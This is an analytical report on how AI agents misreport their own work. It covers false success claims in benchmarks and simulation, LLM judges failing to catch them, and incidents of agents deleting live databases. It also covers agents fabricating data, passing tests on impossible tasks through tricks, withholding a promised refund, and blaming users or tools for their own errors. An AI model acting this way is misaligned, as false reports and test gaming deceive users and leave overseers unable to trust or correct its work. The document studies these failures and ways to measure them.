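In the AppWorld results, the agent's report is a single word in a database, so there is no message to interpret. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail" and dropped the runs with no report. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent reported "success".

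All the false reports from these two agent designs were claims of success. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. All 454 of their "fail" reports were true.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the 75.8% is weak evidence about current agents. The pattern within the failures is more likely to hold for them. The strongest signs of a false success were sequences of commands that repeatedly read data but changed nothing. Failures that the models reported tended to contain repeated attempts at the same change, such as placing an order two or three times.

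This makes sense if agents mostly report the failures they run into. An agent that gets an error when it tries to place an order can report that error, but an agent that never tries has no error to report. The differences between apps fit this explanation. Agents claimed success in 65% of failed tasks involving Amazon, where the work required orders and payments, and in 94.5% of those involving Spotify, where much of the work was looking things up.

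The share was also higher on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for those that reported failure, so the first group seems to have stopped too soon. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that reported failure (51 compared with 34), so stopping early can't explain those cases.

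### Why AI judges missed them

Companies that run agents often have another language model read the record of a job and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on the customer-service runs, measuring whether they rated false successes as more likely to have failed than real successes. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Some prompts gave the judge a checklist or told it to go through the conversation turn by turn. One included the benchmark's own specification of the task, with the actions the agent should have taken, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.63.

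The judges recognized failures that agents admitted but tended to miss those that agents reported as successes. Advani attributes this to the judges' trust in confident closing language. Although both kinds of run had failed, the judges usually gave the admitted failures a higher probability of having failed. For three of the judges, the average gap was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

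Trust in the closing message can't be the whole explanation. In one version of the test the judges didn't see that message, and in another they saw only the customer's requests and the tool records. If trust in the message were the only problem, their scores should have risen sharply. Without the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. The judges evidently also had trouble working out from the records whether the job was done. A run can fail over a single wrong detail in a long sequence of correct steps, and a judge has to spot it. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models might do better.

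The paper also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54. This result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and all 200 runs were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time with full confidence, and its AUROC would have been 0.5.

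Advani had more success with a simple classifier that learned from labeled examples the words and phrases that tend to occur in false successes. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks not seen in training. It did nearly as well without the closing message, so the signs of a false success are spread through the conversation. But a classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached only about 0.69, so it would need new examples for each kind of work.

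The paper's most striking comparison between the two methods is unfair to the judges. In the paper, reviewing the 10% of runs that look most suspicious catches 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the figures for correct and false alarms imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is right. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

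### A robot that reports on its own errands

The same kind of false report occurs when the task is physical, at least in simulation. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated household robot with a wheeled base and one arm. The model could call tools to look around, move, and grab and place objects. It finished by calling another tool, End-Task, to report success or failure and summarize what it had done. The researchers then checked the objects' positions in the simulator.

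The robot had two tasks. The first was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them.

| Model | Runs of the shelf task | Succeeded | Runs of the swap task | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
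| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run, including the roughly 75 in which the swap failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success in some failed runs, and both considerably overestimated their success rates. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so the experiment can't show how it would have reported a failure. Claude also had only 34 runs, all from the same starting positions.

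Shaji and colleagues call the reported status the model's "believed" success, but they measured only what the model reported. Some failures do look like sincere mistakes. After finishing the first task, a model sometimes refused to start the second, reporting that it was already done. The researchers counted this as a failure if the refusal continued through ten requests.

False reports can also harm later attempts. The robot saved each End-Task report, labelled with the model's own verdict, in a memory it could search before its next attempt. If the model had failed but reported success, the robot could retrieve the failed plan as a good example. Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap task as it accumulated memories, and the researchers suspect that mislabelled runs were the cause. This is plausible but unproven, since the change was small and the other models mostly stayed the same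 or improved a little.

The results are weaker evidence about the best available systems. The researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen in heavily compressed versions, which can make a model worse, and none of the four models is recent. A real robot would also face problems the simulation left out, such as a mug slipping from its grip, so it would have more failures to report and worse information about them.

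### The Replit database

The best-known case outside the laboratory began with an overly pessimistic report. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database and then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked.

The agent made the situation sound worse than it was, so this was not a false success. A user who believed the agent would have given up recoverable data. The claim was also easy to check by attempting the rollback with Replit's own tools, which was more reliable than the agent's opinion about whether it would work.

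The case shows that an agent in ordinary use can give a false account of damage it caused. One case can't show how often this happens, and this one became famous because the loss was dramatic and the user described it in public. If an agent had deleted a test file and wrongly called it unrecoverable, the error would have attracted no attention.

### Nearly 700 incidents from X

The largest collection of such cases is in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. The researchers searched X for posts between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI together with signs of deception or shock, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They found about 3.4 million. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence.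 After duplicates were removed, 698 incidents had a score of 5 or more.

The report defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer, but an incident could qualify for its collection if an agent merely disobeyed an instruction, even openly. The total of 698 incidents is therefore not a count of lies, and the report doesn't count false claims of completion separately.

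Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved files to disk when it had only kept their contents in the text it was working from. The user asked twice whether the files were there, and both times the model said they were. The data was lost when the software condensed the earlier part of the conversation. Another system reported profits and win rates from tests of a trading strategy, but it had never run the tests. An agent based on Kimi, a Chinese model, failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, Grok told a user that human reviewers were considering her edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and gave her ticket numbers for reviews that didn't exist.

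In another case, an agent called CofounderGPT kept announcing that it had fixed a bug in a dashboard, then invented data that made the fix appear to work. Common Dreams (2026), a news site, quotes the agent as saying, "I didn't think of it as lying when I did it." The agent added that it had been rushing so that the user would stop being angry. The invented data is good evidence of a false report, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of a motive, because the agent produced it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and it is a self-report that nobody could check.

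#### What the selection leaves out

A false success gets into this collection only if the user discovers it. If an agent reports a refund that never arrives and the customer never checks, nobody posts about it. The user must also have an account on X, find the case remarkable enough to share, and be free to share it, which company programmers often aren't when it involves their employer's code. For these reasons, Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but they add that nobody can tell by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

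The search also excludes the ordinary successes and honest failures needed to calculate a rate. People rarely post screenshots of an agent correctly reporting that it saved a file. The collection can show that false reports occur in real use, but not how often. It also can't be used to rank companies, because the most popular coding agent would collect the most complaints even if it were the most honest.

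The evidence for individual cases varies too. Users can fake screenshots or crop out the instructions that led to an odd reply, but shared chat links are hard to forge. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. At that level, a scheming-related explanation seemed more likely than a mundane one, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

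Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts, including those about itself. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is easier to match than one person's scores. The researchers also chose Opus from nine models based on its performance on those same posts, which would tend to inflate its agreement score.

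The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Common Dreams described this as AI models scheming against users nearly five times as often, a stronger claim than the report makes. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole rise. But many more people were using agents by March, several companies had released new ones, and users may have learned to post better evidence. As with hospital incident reports, a higher count can mean more errors or better detection, and here it can also mean that agents are doing more work.

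### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Developers have the records that a search of X lacks, including conversations that nobody complained about. They publish some of their findings in system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran on a new model. The figures are the developer's own, and outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a measure called "misrepresenting work completion", which covers cases where Claude doesn't accurately state how much of a request it has fulfilled, for example by not mentioning that part of a program is only a placeholder. The measure is broader than a false success, because a report can leave out unfinished work even when every sentence in it is true.

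Anthropic compared how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 misrepresented their work, using two methods that gave opposite results. First, it had other Claude models look for the problem in conversations from late January 2026, when it was trying out the two models side by side. Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work more often than Opus 4.5. Then Anthropic took conversations in which two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had shown the problem, and had each Opus model write the reply again five times. Opus 4.6 repeated the problem less often than Opus 4.5.

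Both results can be right. The second method tests whether a model repeats its predecessors' false reports, so it can't reveal new situations in which only the new model goes wrong. Opus 4.6 might also take on longer jobs, which have more unfinished parts it could fail to mention. Or the second method may be biased. When a model asked a question or used a tool earlier than the original model had, Anthropic often couldn't score the reply and excluded it.

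Neither method gives the rate in ordinary use, because both started from conversations that users had rated or that automatic filters had flagged as possibly harmful. Anthropic also acknowledges that it hadn't fully validated the automatic judgements for some categories.

#### Impossible tasks

In a related experiment, models received programming tasks that were impossible as written. A model could either report this or use a trick to pass the tests without solving the problem. The table shows how often each model used a trick.

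| Model | With minimal instructions | When told to report unreasonable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

A model could use a trick and admit it, so a trick is not necessarily a false report. The published rates don't separate tricks the model admitted from those it didn't. The second prompt included an instruction not to write code that merely fitted the tests and two requests to report any problem with the task. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 used tricks less than half as often, but still did so in nearly a quarter of attempts. The large drop suggests that many of the tricks were not caused by a failure to see that the task was impossible.

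#### A wrong tool and an unsent refund

In one episode from the same system card, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. The user would have received the correct answer but never learned that the tool was broken.

Anthropic traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. That earlier result outweighed the tool's output, so the error doesn't seem to have begun as an attempt to deceive. But just after the model wrote "491", internal patterns that researchers associate with deception and false information became active. Anthropic concludes that the model then recognised its statement as misleading, though it didn't correct it. The patterns might also respond to any mismatch in the text, so the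 evidence for recognition is only suggestive.

The second episode resembles the airline example. Andon Labs, an outside company, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business. The model promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund, and later wrote in its reasoning, "I told Bonnie I'd refund her but I actually didn't send the payment." It considered telling her that the refund had gone through, called that dishonest, decided to pay, and then leaned towards not paying because every dollar counted.

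An outside check would give the same result for Bonnie's refund and the airline customer's, because both payments are missing. The airline agent may have had nothing in its records to show that the refund had failed. Opus 4.6 had it in writing that Bonnie had not been paid, so a better check would not have helped. Its instructions probably mattered more, since they described its year-end bank balance as the only measure of its performance.

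#### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (24 July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. It also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In *AgentTime*, by contrast, Opus 5 usually scored its finished programs too low. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns answers to questions and the second concerns a request to grade a long piece of work.

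The later card divides honesty into different categories from the earlier one. It has separate sections on invented facts, overconfidence, "uncritically reporting flawed results" and "lazy investigation", as well as the *MASK* test of whether statements match beliefs. None of these headings matches "misrepresenting work completion". Passing on a flawed result without comment is a different mistake from hiding unfinished work, so a low rate of the first would not show that Opus 5 had improved on the second.

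Anthropic also found that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but invents factual claims slightly more often. This can happen if a model declines fewer questions. In a hypothetical example, Opus 4.8 might get 50 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 30, while Opus 5 might get 60 right, get 25 wrong and decline 15. Similarly, an agent that reported "I couldn't finish this" less often could complete more jobs and also make more false claims of completion.

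## When a system explains its failure by blaming someone else

An airline customer whose refund never arrived is likely to ask the airline's automated agent what went wrong, and she will probably act on its explanation. If the agent says that her bank rejected the payment, she will call the bank. But if the agent never sent the payment command, the bank will find nothing, and the next customer's refund may fail in the same way.

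### Attribution and the self-serving bias

Psychologists have long sorted the causes people give for a result into internal ones (effort and ability) and external ones (the difficulty of the task and luck). *Talent or Luck?* (2025) used these causes to test how language models explain other people's results, and found that the models gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure.

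The self-serving bias is the tendency to credit one's successes to oneself and blame one's failures on outside causes. A student might say she passed one exam because she studied hard and failed the next because the questions were unfair. She may be protecting her pride, but in 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that the pattern could also arise without any such motive, because people usually expect to succeed and look for an unusual cause when they don't. A machine could therefore show the bias even if it has nothing like pride.

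One false excuse doesn't establish a bias. A system that is bad at finding causes will blame others for some of its own faults and blame itself for some of theirs. It shows a bias only if it makes the first mistake more often than the second. Even then, the reason may be uneven evidence, since a broken tool often prints an error message while a misread instruction leaves no trace. A tester would therefore want to know whether someone else reading the same record would make the same mistakes.

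The tester also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Suppose the software around a model drops the start of a long conversation, and the model then fails to follow an instruction given there. The model's developer may call this an outside fault, but a user who bought the whole product would not. In this section, the system includes the model and the software that runs it, but not users, tools or other agents.

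### The o3 conversations

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published conversations with a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no tool for running code, but it claimed to have run some. In one conversation the user pointed out that a hash it had given was wrong, and the model blamed the user.

A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a text, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. A model that runs no code can do little more than guess at a hash, so its answer would almost certainly have been wrong whatever the user had typed. The accusation still sounded reasonable, because a stray space in the user's copy would have produced a different hash.

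In another conversation, o3 said a number was wrong because it had mistyped it while copying. The model accepted the blame, but its explanation was false. A copying mistake implies that a program had produced the correct number, and no program had run. By admitting to a small mistake, the model kept up the larger false claim that it had run one. An accurate explanation of a failure therefore has to identify both what went wrong and who was responsible.

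These conversations are now old, and there are too few of them to show how often o3 made excuses. Later models have been no more reliable on a simpler question of the same kind. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models can tell which outside information, such as a user's suggestion, a tool's output or a claim of expertise, influenced an answer. No frontier model it tested was accurate across the different types of information. For several types, the small open model Qwen3-8B credited the information with influencing the answer in about half of the cases where the information had made no difference.

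Frontier models seem hard to mislead. Wrong suggestions from a user influenced their answers 0.6% to 5.9% of the time on trivia, and 3.1% to 11.8% of the time on questions about common misconceptions. But a user who asks "Did my hint throw you off?" still can't rely on the reply.

### The bugs of the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment by AI Digest. According to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, it puts models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in a shared environment and gives them open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has a computer with internet access and talks to the others in a chat.

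Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025, and one of its early projects was an online T-shirt shop. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini describes two weeks of system failures. The button for publishing a product stopped responding, a drawing program opened whenever it tried to proceed, and then its terminal, browser and email broke. According to an editor's note, most of these "bugs" were Gemini's own mistakes. It tended to misclick or fill in fields incorrectly, and then blame the system.

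*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, gives the fullest account, though they call it "far from a rigorous or scientific document". It describes a week in which Gemini led the other agents in documenting 26 bugs. A bug from another occasion shows how such a report could arise. Gemini believed the toolbar had a chat icon, which didn't exist. When it clicked where it expected the icon to be, the calculator opened, and this became the "chat-to-calculator bug".

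The Village's director eventually told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote in its memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, that all its failures had come from its own mistakes. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. The volunteer could not, and Gemini 3 Pro recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing, without mentioning the director. If the observers are right, this is the other half of the self-serving bias, attributing success to oneself.

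#### How the belief spread

Kozobarich and Horwitz also watched the Claude models, which they consider the steadiest in the Village, gradually come to believe that the platform was broken. Some stopped attempting tasks they could have done. At times the agents decided that the staff were deceiving them or committing an "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy".

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how other agents pick up one agent's false belief, document it and base decisions on it. Repetition then looks like confirmation. If five agents report a bug but four of them have only read the first one's report, only one agent has observed the problem. An agent that stops trying also stops collecting evidence that might prove the report wrong.

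#### When the platform was at fault

The staff run the platform, so they also had a stake in the matter when they blamed user error. The Post Office similarly told sub-postmasters that they, rather than Horizon, were at fault. In the Village's favour, a person tried to reproduce the bugs and failed, and logs of the agents' clicks exist.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 that may contain errors, says the agent had real trouble with its browser and with entering text. It also says Gemini blames its tools before checking and retracts only when someone shows it the logs. Another model-written summary from AI Digest reports that Gemini spent three days debugging Firefox from the command line and fixed the problem. If that is accurate, something outside Gemini was probably broken, and an agent that had blamed itself and given up would not have fixed it.

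Kozobarich and Horwitz don't say how many of the 26 bugs were real, so the case gives no rate of false blame. An agent can also exaggerate a real tool failure. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with large sets of tools, found that models often treated a recoverable error as permanent and didn't retry or look for an alternative. "The booking service is down" correctly blames the service, but it is a poor explanation if the service would have answered a second request.

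### Telling a model that it has failed

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases known from psychology. To test for self-serving bias, they described a management task and told the model that it had either failed or succeeded. The model then rated, from 1 to 7, how far internal factors explained its performance. The score is the rating after success minus the rating after failure, divided by the larger of the two, so ratings of 7 after success and 3 after failure give 4/7, or 0.57.

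GPT-4o's self-serving bias averaged 0.59, which looks strong. It also seems unusually high compared with other models. The study's chart appears to list biases from strongest to weakest, and self-serving bias comes below one that averages 0.24 across all the models, so its own average is probably no higher than that.

The difference between the ratings could be reasonable. Suppose a task succeeds only if the model does its part and nothing outside goes wrong, and each of these happens independently 80% of the time. The model has done its part in every success. It is at fault in 20% of attempts, and 36% of attempts fail, so it is at fault in only 56% of failures. A model that gave itself full credit for successes and about half the blame for failures would be right, yet ratings of 7 and 4 would produce a bias score of 0.43.

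The larger difficulty is that the failure is made up. The model hasn't done the task, so it has no record to read, and there is no true cause against which to judge its ratings. It has to write what a manager might say about a result, and managers in its training text probably make excuses. This shows how a model completes a story about failure. It could behave quite differently after a real failure, because the conversation would contain the commands it had issued, the replies and its own earlier claims.

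In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge whether an action was safe or a piece of code correct, and changed only how the action appeared. In the baseline, it came in a user message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model judged it in the same reply that had produced it, or in a later reply in the same conversation. Models rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output. Merely telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

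Models favoured their own work mainly when it was bad. When they rated their own software patches in a new conversation, the ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself.

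An AUROC of 0.99 is far better than Kaddour and colleagues found when fresh instances judged finished repairs, so these patches were probably easier to tell apart. Khullar and colleagues also asked models to judge actions, not to identify the causes of failures. But a model that doesn't judge its own step as bad is unlikely to name it when asked what went wrong.

### Finding the agent at fault

Assigning a cause is harder when several agents share a job, as in the Village. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, with each failure labeled by the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong.

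An agent's mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct one and the later steps follow from the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the blame.

A team might have one agent that looks up a country's population, a second that calculates a rate and a third that checks the answer. If the first returns the figure for the wrong year and the third fails to notice, fixing either step would correct the answer. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the rule assigns blame to the first agent. This is a sensible convention, but a manager who added the third agent to catch such errors might reasonably blame it instead. The rule also applies only to the agents' own steps, so it can't attribute a failure to a user who asked for the wrong country.

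Three experts labelled the cause of each failure by reading the logs, which took each of them between 23 and 31 hours. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun the corrected versions to check the labels, so the "true" causes in this test are the experts' judgments.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the logs. Its best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and another method found the right step 14.2% of the time. Picking at random would have found the agent in about 21% of cases and the step in about 12%, so the model was useful for identifying the agent but nearly useless for finding the step. On long logs from a hand-built team, no method came within five steps of the error in more than 43% of cases.

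GPT-4o also powered the agents in most of the teams, so it was often judging the work of copies of itself. It did better when the researchers gave it the correct answer to the original question, which an agent explaining its own failure wouldn't normally have. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better, though all of these models are now old. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists several later tests and methods. *BLADE* (2026) addresses the problem in the population example by tracing how each agent used what it received. It distinguishes errors an agent introduced from those it inherited and those it repaired.

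### A fair measurement with planted faults

A tester can avoid most arguments over what caused a failure by planting the cause. The tester starts with tasks that the system normally completes and plants one fault in each. Some faults go in the user's instruction, such as a wrong account number. Others go in a tool, which might silently drop every tenth record. The rest go in the system's own work. After each failure, the tester neutrally asks the system what caused it and compares the answer with the planted fault.

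The table shows invented results for 200 failures, half of them the system's own fault.

| True cause | Failures | System blamed itself | Blamed the user | Blamed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's own step | 100 | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| User's instruction | 50 | 6 | 38 | 6 |
| Tool | 50 | 4 | 5 | 41 |

The system blamed others for 35 of its 100 own faults. It blamed itself for 10 of the 100 outside faults. The difference is its net external bias:

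net external bias = 35% − 10% = 25 percentage points.

A system that always blames others would score +100, and one that always blames itself would score −100. A system that tosses a coin would blame others for half of its own faults and itself for half of theirs, and score zero. Because a zero can mean either perfect attribution or random guessing, a report has to give both rates alongside the difference. In this example the system named the right cause in 144 of the 200 cases, or 72%. Another 11 answers blamed the wrong outsider, an error the net figure does not count.

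With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the 25-point bias runs from about 14 to 36 points. That is enough to show a bias towards blaming others, but the interval is too wide to rank two similar systems.

#### What an accusation is worth to the user

The same rates give a different result in ordinary use, where failures won't be split evenly between the system and others. Suppose the system causes 80 of every 100 failures, as may have been true of Gemini in the Village. It blames others for 35% of those 80, which is 28 false accusations. It also blames others for 90% of the 20 failures it didn't cause. In those 18 cases it is right that it wasn't at fault, though it may blame the wrong party. Its denials are therefore correct in only 18 of 46 cases, or 39%.

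This is why a system's general error rate matters even to someone who only wants to know about one failure. A user who finds that a tool almost never breaks should put less trust in any report that it has broken.

#### Separating bias from ignorance

A net bias of 25 points may arise because the system's own faults are harder to see. To check this, the tester can give a second copy of the model the complete record of each failure, presented as somebody else's work. If the copy also blames outsiders for 35 of the 100 faults, the records are misleading and the system isn't favouring itself. If the copy blames outsiders for only 20, the other 15 points of the bias come from the system judging its own work.

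The hardest fault to plant is one in the system's own step. The tester can edit the conversation so that an error seems to be the model's, but Khullar and colleagues found that models judge actions most leniently when they actually produced them. A better method is to collect errors that the system makes by itself and confirm each one by correcting that step and rerunning the task. This takes longer, and the sample includes only faults that somebody managed to find.

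Many real failures have two causes. For example, a user writes "delete the old files" without saying which are old, and the agent deletes last month's accounts without asking. A clearer instruction or a question from the agent would have prevented this, so the tester should accept either cause as an answer and give full marks for naming both. The system should also be allowed to answer that it doesn't know, as long as the tester counts how often it does, because a system that always gave that answer would show no bias but would never help explain a failure.

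### Accepting blame for someone else's fault

A system can also be too ready to accept blame. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when someone accuses them of a fault they didn't commit. In each of the 365 tasks they built, the work was correct to begin with. The agent had either just done and checked the work itself or taken over earlier work along with a record of why it was right.

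The work was then blamed, in a message or a file, for a later problem. The agent could find evidence in favour of the work, but the fact that would clear it was out of reach, for example on another company's dashboard. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information. Afterwards the researchers ran automatic checks to see whether the agent had broken anything.

| Model | Accepted the false accusation | Damaged correct work |
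|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The table shows seven of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code. The middle column includes partial acceptance. Another model judged the runs for that column, and it agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases they checked. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the difference between 3.5% and 41% is too large for the judging model's errors to explain.

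In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections. It removed the setting anyway and took the site off HTTPS. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work more than three times as often as it accepted blame. Agents can evidently deny an accusation and still act on it, so a tester who read only their replies would miss most of the harm. How often an agent accepts blame also depends on the software it runs in. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 41% of the accusations in Claude Code and 55% in another agent program, Hermes.

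The agents did not defend work better when they had just checked it. On average, they used the evidence slightly less for work they had just finished than for work they had inherited. This is surprising because Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own output leniently. But nobody accused the models of anything in that experiment, and the two studies mostly used different models. A model could overrate its work when asked to judge it and still back down when someone insists that the work is faulty.

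Every accusation in Mao and colleagues' test was false, so a system that blamed the user every time, as o3 did over the hash, would have a perfect score in the middle column. The results fill in only the part of the planted-fault table where the fault lies elsewhere. A tester would have to include true accusations to learn whether Claude Sonnet 5 judges accusations well or just rejects them whether or not they are true.

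### Why a confession does not establish the cause

Systems sometimes blame themselves without diagnosing the failure. PC Gamer describes a user's attempt to have Gemini fix a programming bug. As its attempts kept failing, Gemini called itself "an absolute fool", "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". These statements don't identify which line of code to change. Their intensity also doesn't show how much of the failure was Gemini's fault, since a bug in someone else's code could have produced the same series of failures.

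In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, and then wrote a detailed confession listing the safety rules it had broken. A reader can check the list against the agent's instructions and commands, and it may be entirely correct, but it doesn't explain why the agent broke the rules. If the rules were in its instructions all along, reading them didn't prevent the deletion.

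Any model given the same instructions and log could write the same list, in the first person and with the same remorse, so a fluent confession doesn't show that the agent has special knowledge of its own reasons. When a user demands an explanation, the model produces one that fits the conversation so far, which after a database deletion means a detailed apology. Claims about motives, such as "I was rushing" from the agent that invented data for its dashboard, are the least reliable part. *Did the Model Use That?* shows that models often can't even report whether a hint changed their answer.

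Engineers can test this kind of explanation. Suppose an agent says that it deleted a database because it assumed the command would affect only a test copy. An engineer can restore a harmless duplicate of the system to the moment before the deletion and run the agent 50 times from there, then do another 50 runs with an added line stating that the command also affects live data. If the agent deletes the database in 20 of the first 50 runs but only 2 of the second 50, the explanation has good support. If it deletes the database 20 times in both sets, the agent was probably wrong about its reason.

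Accepting too much blame also harms everyone who depends on the system. After a full confession, people may stop investigating before they ask why an agent had permission to delete a live database and whether it could also reach the backups. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 blamed a switch and left the software faults in place, and an agent that blames itself for a faulty permission system would likewise leave that system unfixed.

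### How people respond to a machine that blames them

In a 2010 experiment by Victoria Groom, Clifford Nass and colleagues, people taught a robot their preferences. The robot then performed badly and blamed the person, itself or the two of them as a team. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two.

The experiment measured how people felt about the robot, and the experimenters scripted whom it blamed, so the results can't show that people recognise when blame is accurate. They suggest that a machine could win approval by taking the blame whether or not it was at fault, and could lose approval by correctly pointing out that the user had typed the wrong account number. A company that relied on customer ratings would therefore have trouble telling whether its agents' explanations were honest or just polite.

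People also have a self-serving bias. In a study by Youngme Moon published in 2003, people who made purchase decisions with a computer's help tended to blame the computer for bad results and take credit for good ones, although this tendency was weaker if they had earlier shared personal information with the computer. When a user and a chatbot blame each other for a wrong booking, the user's denial can't be taken as fact either. Comparing the saved text of the user's request with the command the chatbot sent provides better evidence than either account.

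## Why self-reports go wrong

A false self-report can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. An agent that has lost the record of its work needs a better log, but a log won't help an agent whose training rewarded it for sounding successful. Researchers have mostly tested the proposed causes one at a time, often on models that are now old, so their experiments are better evidence that a cause exists than of how much it contributes.

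### Scoring that rewards guessing

A student who doesn't know an answer should guess if a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. Most tests of language models follow the same rule. Suppose that a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing never loses, and it gains whenever p is above zero.

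Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set L = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then

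p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

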